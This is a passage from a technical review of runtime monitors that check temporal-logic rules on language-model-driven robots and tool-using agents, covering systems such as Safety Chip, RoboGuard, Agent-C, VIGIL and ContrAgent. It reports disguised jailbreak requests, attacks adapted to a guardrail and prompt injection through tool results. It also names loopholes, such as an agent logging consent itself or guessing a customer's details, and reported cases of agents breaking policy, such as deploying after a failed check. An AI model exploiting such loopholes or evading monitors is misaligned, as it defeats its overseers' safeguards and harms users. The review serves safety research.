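A language model can direct a robot by breaking an instruction such as "put the salmon in the fridge" into named steps, like "walk to the kitchen" and "open the fridge". Other software then carries out each step. Because the steps have names, a monitor can check them against LTL rules before the robot moves. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Without named steps, it is much harder to tell in advance which rule a movement would break.

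### How Safety Chip works

The monitor that Yang and colleagues built in 2023, called Safety Chip, checks named steps of this kind. It works as follows.

1. A designer writes each rule in English, and a language model translates it into LTL.
2. An expert checks the formula.
3. Software joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
4. The language model directing the robot proposes one action at a time. The monitor works out how the action would change the propositions and which automaton state would follow.
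5. If no continuation from that state can satisfy the formula, the monitor removes the action. A language model then writes a short explanation of the violation, the software adds it to the agent's prompt, and the agent proposes another action.

In one run, the agent had to deliver a book, and a rule required it to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. When the agent proposed to pick up the book, the monitor removed the action and returned an explanation that included the coffee machine. The agent then went to the machine before coming back for the book. Without an explanation, the agent would probably propose a similar action again, because its prompt would be unchanged. Only the automaton determines whether an action breaks a rule, so a bad explanation can waste time but cannot let a forbidden action through.

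A single action can change several propositions. In the book delivery, the robot passed a lamp and went through a hallway on its way to the bedside table, and rules applied to both. The monitor therefore has to predict the robot's route as well as its destination. Yang and colleagues assume these predictions are always right.

Unlike a shield, Safety Chip looks ahead only in the automaton. So it would let the robot open a fridge whose broken door will not close again, even if a rule requires closing the door afterwards.

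### What the Safety Chip experiments found

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to direct a simulated robot in 20 household tasks, with one to five rules per task. Each task's prompt included an example with the right sequence of actions, so the experiment mainly tested whether the agent could adapt a known plan to the rules. In the "Four Room" version, the rules concerned only which rooms the robot could enter and when. The "mobile manipulation" version added rules about objects.

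| How the rules reached the agent | Four Room: tasks completed | Four Room: rules kept | Mobile manipulation: tasks completed | Mobile manipulation: rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| In the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| In the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

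More precise English hardly helped, so ambiguous wording was not the main reason the agent broke rules in its prompt. GPT-4 is an old model, however, and newer ones would probably do better. In the Four Room test, the safe completion rate was between 60% and 76% with unchecked formulas, and 98% after experts checked them. Translation errors caused some tasks to fail and let some violations through.

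The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the simulator supplied the truth value of every proposition, and the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation. The results show that the monitor worked as designed and left the tasks achievable, but they provide no evidence about how it would perform on a robot that has to recognise an open fridge through a camera.

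As in the book delivery, some rules were liveness properties, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Forgetting a required action counted against an agent as much as entering a forbidden room. The agent that received no rules could not know that these actions were required, which probably explains part of its low score.

Yang and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot on two tasks with up to ten rules each. Safety Chip kept the rules in every run and completed 98% of tasks. With the rules only in the prompt, the agent also completed 98% of tasks but kept the rules in just 34% of runs, and in no run with more than five rules. A third system, in which the language model wrote a whole program in advance, completed 53% of tasks and kept the rules in 55% of runs. The researchers assumed that the formulas were correct and that nothing failed mechanically.

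In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The two systems without a monitor attempted the task anyway and broke the rules. Safety Chip detected the contradiction and stopped without entering an unsafe state.

### Writing rules for the robot's surroundings

Safety Chip's rules name particular rooms and objects, so someone has to write new ones for each building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from general rules instead: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. Its system, RoboGuard, uses a language model to turn these into LTL formulas for the robot's current surroundings.

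The robot's mapping software keeps a graph of nearby regions and objects. The rule-writing model receives this graph, the general rules and a list of the robot's commands. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user cannot directly prompt it to drop a rule. A separate language model plans the task.

Suppose the map shows a chemical spill in region 7. The rule-writing model might produce

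G ¬*goto7*,

where *goto7* is true when the robot's current command is to go to region 7. If a user asks about a box there, the planner might propose going to region 3, going to region 7 and inspecting the box. RoboGuard runs this plan through the automaton for the formula, which rejects it at the second command.

Ravichandran and colleagues aim for a repaired plan that follows the original as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm either returns an acceptable plan unchanged or replaces an unacceptable one with the safety formula as the only requirement. In the example, the robot could satisfy the formula by standing still, without even going to region 3. Safety Chip would remove only the second command and request another.

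Formulas about commands can also miss the fact that matters. For rules against blocking a passage, RoboGuard's prompt suggests formulas of the form

G(*gotoexit* → F ¬*gotoexit*).

This formula is meant to let the robot pass through an exit but not stay there, and any plan that ends with the command to go to the exit violates it. But if the robot goes to the exit and then answers a question, the proposition *gotoexit* becomes false and the formula holds, although the robot is still in the doorway. A proposition about the robot's position would avoid this error.

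### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering restricted areas, secretly watching people and injuring them. They wrote ten requests for each and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, which gave 210 tests per attack method. Some methods disguised the request to get past the planner's own refusals, and the most demanding ones adapted the disguise to RoboGuard's responses.

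| Type of request | Harmful behaviour without RoboGuard | Harmful behaviour with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised with a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguised by an automated method | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adapted to RoboGuard | – | 2.5–5.2% |

Attackers who could see both the robot's map and the generated formulas had the highest rate, 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, disguised requests succeeded in all 35 tests without RoboGuard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 independent tests would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

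RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of the harmless tasks. But many of these tasks, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit, were unlikely to conflict with the rules, so they reveal little about how RoboGuard handles tasks that take a robot close to a hazard for a good reason.

The rule-writing model produced better formulas when it first reasoned step by step. In a separate test in a simulated office building, removing this reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making the model's output more random raised the share to 25.7%.

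Another test gave robots different rules for different jobs. A disaster-response robot had to avoid hazards and stay out of rescuers' way, but had no privacy rule, since its job was to find people. A construction robot had to respect privacy and avoid harming people, but was allowed into hazardous areas. Across both jobs, attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.5% with it, and the robots still completed all the harmless tasks. Designers can therefore change the general rules without retraining a model, although this test covered only two kinds of harmful behaviour per job.

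### What remains guaranteed when a model writes the rules

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated safety formula, whatever the planner proposes. The formula depends on the scene but not directly on the instruction, so this part of the guarantee also holds for new tasks. They do not prove that the formula captures the general rule. They attribute the failures in their tests to missing or unsuitable formulas, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon.

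Experts can review a fixed list of rules in advance. If a model instead writes new formulas for every scene, it can make a new mistake each time, and experts can't check every formula while the robot waits.

The formulas also cover only what is on the map. In one real-world test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard generated no restriction and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard produced a formula that kept the robot away from them. If the mapping software had failed to detect the person, the formulas would not have protected them.

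Designers could reduce these risks by using the model only to label regions as hazardous or not. The formula G ¬*goto7* expresses a judgement that region 7 is hazardous. An expert could instead write the fixed rule G ¬*inhazard* once, and the model's labels would determine which regions it covers. The model could still mislabel a region, but it could no longer choose the wrong temporal operator.

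*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to household objects. Its rules refer to properties, such as being fragile or raw, which a database assigns to 262 kinds of objects and fixtures. Under one rule, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch clean things until it has been sanitised. The rule applies to a new kind of meat as soon as someone lists that meat as raw.

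Other systems rely more on rules written by people or fit the rules more closely to the task. *LabGuard* (2026) compiles written laboratory rules into monitors. One monitor prevents the release of chlorine gas by blocking any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses a contract for each task, with conditions that must always hold, preconditions for particular actions and conditions for stopping. Such contracts can be more precise than general rules, but misunderstanding an unfamiliar task could produce the wrong contract.

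### How often vision-language-action models break rules

A vision-language-action model outputs short sequences of continuous movements, so a monitor has no list of named actions from which to remove the unsafe ones. According to *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026), existing models have no formal mechanism for ensuring that they follow temporal rules while they run. Researchers have so far used LTL mostly to measure how often the models break rules.

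Huang and colleagues tested seven models on 90 simulated tasks with ten rule templates. Some of the templates are liveness properties, such as "every released object eventually settles". On simple tabletop tasks, the models that completed more tasks also broke fewer rules per opportunity. On more complex kitchen tasks, the models that completed more tasks tended to break more rules per opportunity, but this trend was not statistically significant because only five models were tested. Violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 on the shortest kitchen tasks to about 0.075 on the longest.

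*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only safety properties. One rule, written with weak until, requires the robot to close a jar before lifting it. The monitor records violations in 200 simulated tasks but never intervenes.

Without additional training, the models broke no rule in 78–83% of runs, but they completed fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of this apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues then trained four models on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule. The safe completion rate rose to between 7.5% and 29.8%, though 6–21% of successful runs still broke a rule.

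For each of three models, Peng and colleagues also trained separate versions with the rule omitted from the instruction, stated in English, or written as a formula. The table shows the share of runs without a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

| Task and model | No rule given | Rule in English | Rule as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61% | 74% | 69% |
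| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30% | 42% | 33% |
| Stacked objects, π0.5 | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| Stacked objects, GR00T N1.6 | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| Stacked objects, SmolVLA | 22% | 25% | 19% |

Stating the rule helped with the jar, and English helped more than the formula. With stacked objects, where the rule was not to drop or topple anything, neither form helped consistently. This makes sense if the model already avoids toppling things as well as it can, since stating a rule doesn't make it more skilled. A precise formula is of little use as a prompt if nothing enforces it.

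The models also performed poorly under small changes. When Peng and colleagues reworded the instruction but kept the task and rule the same, SmolVLA almost never completed a task safely.

Simulated violation rates may not predict real ones well. Peng and colleagues compared three models in matching simulated and real scenes, with a person judging the real runs. Safe completion rates were strongly correlated between simulated and real scenes (0.88), but violation rates were not (0.09).

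### Training or steering continuous movements

Rules for continuous movement often use signal temporal logic (STL), an extension of temporal logic with numerical thresholds and time limits. For example,

G₍₀,₁₀₎ (*d* ≥ 0.5)

requires a drone to stay at least half a metre from a table for ten seconds, where *d* is the distance in metres. STL also gives each run a score called robustness. For this formula, it is the smallest value of *d* − 0.5 during the ten seconds. A drone that comes within 0.7 metres scores 0.2, and one that comes within 0.4 metres scores −0.1, which is a violation.

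In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a drone's vision-language-action model an STL formula as an extra input. They trained the model first to imitate runs that satisfied the formula, then to prefer those runs over similar ones that violated it. In simulated warehouses, the share of runs that satisfied the formula rose.

| Formulas in the test | Before training | After training | Task success after training |
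|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| New numbers in familiar structures | 50.0% | 74.8% | 92.2% |
| New structures | 56.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

Task success fell by less than two percentage points. Training the model to maximise robustness directly reduced task success much more. In one version, 78.8% of runs satisfied familiar formulas, but task success dropped to 45.0%.

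The model also improved on new formulas, so it clearly learned something general. But it still violated 18–25% of them, and the formulas were randomly generated conditions on the drone's position rather than realistic safety rules. Wang and colleagues also assume that the task and the formula never conflict.

Other methods intervene while the robot is running. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the policy proposes several short movements, and a learned model predicts how each would change the propositions. Each movement *A* gets the score

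U(*A*) = Σ P(*q′* | *A*) · *v*(*q′*),

where P(*q′* | *A*) is the probability that the automaton moves to state *q′*, and *v*(*q′*) measures how promising that state is. The robot executes the movement with the highest score. This works without retraining the policy for each formula, but the best of several candidates may still be unsafe.

*STeP* replaces most of the learned policy with conventional motion planning. A vision-language model writes an STL formula for the task, including persistent constraints such as avoiding an obstacle. Software then splits the formula into subtasks and attaches the persistent constraints to each, so that they still apply after the first step. The controller plans 1.6 seconds ahead, and a monitor prompts the language model for a new plan if a constraint fails.

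On 49 combinations of tasks and constraints, *STeP* had a safe completion rate of 80% and a violation rate of 20%, compared with 14% and 53% for SmolVLA. Part of the gap may exist because *STeP* read the positions of objects directly from the simulator. Its controller treats robustness as one term in a weighted sum, alongside smooth movement and staying close to the planned path. It can therefore accept a small violation to get a smoother path or one closer to the plan, which a shield would not allow.

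Engineers can enforce rules more strongly when they have an explicit model of the system. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes methods that use STL to remove or downgrade unsafe movements during generation, but notes that any guarantee covers only the encoded constraint and the interface through which it acts.

### Reading propositions from images

Huang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both took their propositions from the simulator, but a real robot has to estimate from its sensors whether a jar is closed or a grasp is stable. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) begins to address this problem in planning by generating paths from an STL formula and images, whereas an earlier method needed the exact shapes and positions of objects.

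*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines propositions on embeddings, the numerical summaries of images that neural networks produce. On recordings of real robots, this method tracked the phases of a task more reliably overall than a monitor based on a vision-language model, especially when different phases looked alike.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. A network estimates from images how far each of a fixed set of basic temporal conditions is from being violated. A calibration step then measures on separate examples how wrong these estimates tend to be and sets a safety margin. Afterward, software can evaluate any formula that is a permitted combination of these conditions, without new training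 or calibration.

This suits a robot whose rules change from one scene to the next, because a new formula does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee may fail in a new kind of scene, since calibration of this sort generally requires new images to resemble the calibration examples. Hoxha and colleagues tested their monitor on a single benchmark, a pedestrian crossing. A rule that needs a condition outside the fixed set, such as whether a bottle contains bleach, would still require new training.

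## Temporal rules for tool-using language agents

A language agent acts on software through tool calls. Each call has a name and arguments, such as "get order details" with an order number, and the program running the agent can hold the call until a monitor has checked it. This makes temporal rules easier to enforce on such an agent than on a robot that outputs continuous movements.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor of this kind that checks each tool call with a logic solver. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the language model try again.

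### Rules that refer to data

In an online shop, the customer must log in before the agent opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. LTL has a fixed list of propositions, so designers would need a separate one for every pairing of customer and order. Agent-C's rules can instead refer to the arguments and results of tool calls. In the table, P and Q are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on the data.

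| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | Some call to P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | If a call to P satisfies φ, an earlier call to Q satisfied ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | If a call to P satisfies φ, a later call to Q satisfies ψ |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | A call to P that satisfies φ comes before a call to Q that satisfies ψ |

Designers can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". Forall and Before express safety properties. The other three require something to happen, so they express liveness properties unless "not" negates them.

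The rule about orders uses Before. In first-order logic, which can quantify over steps and data, its main part is

∀*t*: *getorder*(*o*) at *t* → ∃*t′* < *t*: *finduser* at *t′* ∧ *result*(*t′*) = *owner*(*o*).

If the agent opens order *o* at step *t*, it must have looked up a customer at an earlier step *t′*, and the result must match the order's owner. The earlier calls might not reveal who owns the order, so Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply. Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime.

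### Checking a call before it runs

Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows.

1. The language model generates a tool name and arguments.
2. Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and reads any database facts the rules need.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. A solver called Z3 searches for a complete trace that begins this way and satisfies every rule.
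5. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it.

Suppose the agent's first proposed call is to open an order. No later call can put the required customer lookup before it, so the solver finds no acceptable trace and Agent-C refuses the call. In LTL terms, the call would have produced a bad prefix. Agent-C also refuses a call if the solver does not finish within two minutes, so a timeout can block a harmless call but cannot let a forbidden one through.

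Agent-C's solver checks whether some continuation could satisfy the rules, not whether the agent can make one happen. Suppose an airline requires the agent to take payment after holding a seat, and allows payment only after the customer confirms. When a customer asks for a seat, the solver finds the continuation "hold, confirm, pay" and permits the hold. If the customer then leaves, the agent cannot complete the run without breaking a rule. A shield computed from a model in which customers may leave would have blocked the hold until the customer confirmed. Agent-C has no such model, so it is a monitor rather than a shield.

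This difference matters for After, where a permitted call creates an obligation that depends on someone else. An agent can comply with Forall and Before by not making the call, so the difference doesn't matter for them.

### Trying again after a refusal

Refusing a call alone would leave the task unfinished, so Agent-C makes the model generate another one. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can control the output during generation. It goes back to the start of the tool name, keeps the earlier text, and makes the same violation less likely on the next attempt. If only one argument has the wrong type, Agent-C regenerates that argument.

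Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C has to request a whole new reply. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context listing possible reasons.

In one retail task, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, first tried to open an order without identifying the customer. After this attempt was refused, it looked up the customer by name and postcode and then completed the exchange.

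Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on this model. Going back within a reply had a safe completion rate of 42.1% on retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for requesting whole replies. It also used about 40% fewer output tokens. Both methods followed every encoded rule.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far can still satisfy the rules, it can still do so after any call that Agent-C returns. Agent-C returns an ordinary call only after the solver has found an acceptable continuation, and its error messages cannot violate a rule because no rule refers to them. Recording the result of a call also leaves the rules satisfiable, because they can refer only to results that are already known when a later call is checked.

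When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. The marker rules out further calls, so any unmet obligation now counts as a violation. By induction, every run that passes this last check satisfies all the rules.

The theorem does not cover runs that fail the last check. In the airline example, the run would end in an error state with the seat still on hold. So for rules that use After, Agent-C detects an unmet obligation but cannot fulfil it.

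Like the proof for shields, this proof does not refer to the task, so the guarantee also holds for new tasks if the rules and database functions are correct and every action passes through Agent-C.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a written policy and a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial cases to each group. In these cases, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order.

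With Agent-C, every model had a 100% conformance rate in every test, and no agent carried out the harmful goal in any adversarial case. The table gives results on the ordinary tasks for three of the five models, averaged over three trials.

| Domain and model | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe completion without Agent-C | Safe completion with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
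| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The paper's "utility" measure counts only tasks completed without breaking the policy, so Qwen3-32B could not have scored above 37.7% on retail tasks without Agent-C. It scored 53.3% with Agent-C, so the checker turned some rule-breaking runs into safe completions. These results don't show whether the agent finished more tasks overall, because the paper does not report how many tasks it finished while breaking rules without Agent-C.

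The better models gained less from Agent-C because they broke fewer rules to begin with. But in the adversarial retail cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the policy only 23.5% of the time and achieved the customer's forbidden goal 29.4% of the time. In one case, the customer had paid by credit card and the model tried to send the refund to a PayPal account, which the policy in its prompt forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may follow such policies better.

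### What full conformance leaves out

As with Safety Chip, a score of 100% shows only that the monitor enforced the encoded rules, which may not capture the whole policy.

The τ-bench policy requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. Agent-C's trace contains tool calls but not the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records consent. The agent itself calls this tool, so it can satisfy the rule by recording consent without asking the customer.

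Authentication has a similar gap. The rule for opening an order requires a successful lookup by email address or by name and postcode, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied these details. If the agent guesses them correctly, the run still satisfies the rule.

Another formula covers refunds, which must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. For gift cards, the printed condition tests only whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card", so the refund tool or another rule would have to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

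Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of retail rules from the policy, the list of tools and a worked example. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules and the handwritten ones both gave 100% conformance and 42.1% safe completion. Despite the matching scores, the two versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile differ. The handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the person who logged in. The generated version, as printed, requires only a successful login, so a customer could log in and ask for someone else's profile.

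### The "verifier tax"

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found much less encouraging results on the same benchmark. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, citing this study, reports that 94% of unsafe actions were blocked but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed safely.

The study covers 2,970 runs with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and judged each proposed action before it ran. The judge's prompt contained general advice on correctness in one and the actual policy rules in the other. When the judge rejected an action, the agent received a written criticism and could try again.

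| Model and domain | All completions, no checker | Safe, no checker | Safe, checker with general advice | Safe, checker with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The survey's explanation is that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. On this reading, stopping individual actions does little to produce safe results and may even prevent them. The table gives little support for this, because safe completion was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker, and adding one left it about the same or raised it slightly.

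Rejections didn't greatly reduce overall completion either. In runs with a checker, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they had no rejections or software errors, 18.7% when they had only rejections, and 7.7% when they had both. The tasks in these groups may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rejection.

In most of the recorded violations, the agent invented identifiers. For example, one customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated system accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account. This run had no checker, so the agent was not trying to get around a block.

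GPT-OSS-20B used identifiers that failed the audit in 93.7% of its retail runs. The audit's definition covers any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which might include an order number that the customer typed. If so, some of these violations were harmless.

The 94% figure is also hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues describe it in different places as a share of actions, of proposals and of runs. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where the audit found invalid identifiers in almost every run. A checker that stopped 94% of all violations should have left many more clean runs, so the checker and the audit probably applied different standards.

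The checker was a prompted language model, with no formal rule and no guarantee. If it rejected three attempts in one turn, the last one ran anyway. That happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures hardly changed the results. A larger weakness was that the checker could not reliably trace where an identifier came from.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different models and counted different things as violations, so the difference between their safe completion rates, 5% and 53%, can't be attributed to the logic solver alone. For example, an agent that correctly guesses a customer's email address passes Agent-C's login rule but fails the audit by Sah and colleagues.

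A single rule can reduce the safe completion rate to zero. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, scored recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When the scoring also required it to follow every checkable rule, the rate fell to 0% in all three domains. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, the rates were 59%, 26% and 19%.

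Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. A monitor can enforce this safety property if the trace includes the customer's messages as well as tool results. This check would close the gap in Agent-C's login rule, but it would not stop a customer from supplying stolen details.

With a checker, the agents in the verifier tax study needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as they did without one. Much of the increase came from using a language model to plan and check every step.

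### Rules triggered by single actions

AgentSpec, introduced by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun in 2025, enforces rules written by developers instead of using a language-model judge. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. AgentSpec evaluates the condition only when the agent proposes the trigger action.

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. It did less well on rules that depend on earlier calls or stored data. Kamath and colleagues wrote the τ-bench policies in AgentSpec's language and measured conformance of 65–86% on ordinary tasks. In one case, the agent correctly identified a customer but then opened someone else's order.

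AgentSpec still had a slightly higher safe completion rate than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B (38.7% versus 35.8%). AgentSpec's low conformance may be partly due to how a rival team wrote the rules.

### Rules from the tools' own documentation

Companies now distribute "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. Their documentation often includes rules. For example, a skill from the software company Databricks tells the agent to stop if its command-line program is missing or older than a certain version. In LTL, this is roughly

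¬*deploy* W *versionok*.

In a test run, the version check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent went on to issue deployment commands.

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that enforces such documentation. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 translates the text into rules using six patterns, including "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". The model may use only the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. A solver then checks the recorded facts against the rules and identifies the call responsible for any violation.

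Rules can require two calls to involve the same item. In a task that processes dashcam video, for instance, an estimate of the camera's motion must pass validation before another program uses it. Validating the final image instead doesn't satisfy this rule.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 with violations and 80 without. VIGIL caught 69 violations and raised 8 false alarms. AgentSpec caught 34 with 12 false alarms, and a language model that judged the whole run caught 48 with 5 false alarms.

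VIGIL's advantage largely disappeared on two other benchmarks, where a single action is usually enough to identify the violation. On one of them, VIGIL caught 298 violations and AgentSpec caught 290. Keeping the trace therefore helps most when the harm depends on several calls.

VIGIL's errors came from both the trace and the translation of documentation into rules. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace showed only that the script had run, so VIGIL missed the violation. In another, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to one event.

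A malicious skill could also come with documentation that permits its attack. Protection against such a skill would depend on rules from the user's organisation.

### Contracts with a message after each block

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses a third source of rules. A language model drafts them from an organisation's procedures, and people review them before use. Each rule is a contract with two LTL formulas: an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that the approval service provides valid information, and the guarantee might be that refunds stay within the approved limit. If the service fails to provide valid information, ContrAgent's report shows that the agent was not at fault.

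ContrAgent updates the formulas after every call, so the computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the run. It can also test the whole set of contracts for conflicts before the agent starts. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a message such as "call check_policy first". At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any unmet obligations.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedures permit the customer's request in some tasks and forbid it in others.

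| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The language-model judge was safe mainly because it blocked so many actions, including permitted ones. With the rules in the prompt, completion of permitted tasks fell from 87% to 18% as the number of rules per task rose from one or two to ten or more. With ContrAgent, completion stayed at 77% or above.

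Xiao and colleagues applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs with violations and caught about 75%. They attribute the rest to missing rules rather than to errors in reading the traces.

### Comparing the four systems

| System | Source of rules | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Developers, from a policy | Solver searches for an acceptable continuation | 480 s per task, compared with 333 s unrestricted |
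| AgentSpec | Developers | Condition tested when a trigger action occurs | 409 s per task in the same test |
| VIGIL | Language model, from skill documentation | Solver compares rules with recorded facts | 4.4 s per run, including 4.1 s to write the rules |
| ContrAgent | Language model, reviewed by people | LTL formulas updated after each call | 0.1 s per task on SOPBench |

These times come from different tasks and computers, so only Agent-C and AgentSpec are directly comparable. Agent-C's extra time probably includes steps that unrestricted agents wrongly skipped, such as identifying the customer. VIGIL could save most of its time by storing the rules for each skill instead of regenerating them.

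### Whether agents recover from a block

In the SOPBench test, blocking forbidden calls barely reduced completion of permitted tasks. This is the clearest evidence that agents can still complete tasks safely when some calls are blocked. They can recover if the checker is accurate and returns instructions for what to do next.

Agents do not always try again after receiving the message, and in healthcare tasks this lowered completion from 90% to 83%. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 68%. Safety stayed the same because the checker did not depend on the model, but completion fell because the agent relied on the model to recover.

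The small models in the verifier tax study recovered less often. After a safety rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 8 of 25 airline cases (32%) and in none of the three retail cases, which are too few to support a conclusion. No study varied the message after a block while keeping the model and the checker the same, so the effect of better feedback is unknown.

### New tasks and new tools

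Agent-C's results are direct evidence about new tasks that use a fixed set of tools. One set of rules per domain, written from the policy document, covered all the ordinary and adversarial tasks. ContrAgent's SOPBench results are similar, with one set of contracts for each of seven domains. The same contracts worked for different language models because they refer only to tool calls.

ContrAgent's test on prompt injection provides weaker evidence. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails and other tool results contain hostile instructions. The contracts reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the contracts relied on each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a new request would not have one. The agents also could not respond to a block, since the runs had already taken place.

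None of these tests added an unfamiliar tool after the agent's rules were in place. Each Agent-C rule applies only to the tools listed in it, so if a developer added a tool that exports all orders, the rule about opening an order would not cover it and the solver would permit the call. As with a shield, designers would have to block the tool until someone had reviewed it.

VIGIL comes closest to handling new tools, because it generates rules from the documentation supplied with them. Li and colleagues ran it on 216 executions with skill packages from public catalogues and from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations.

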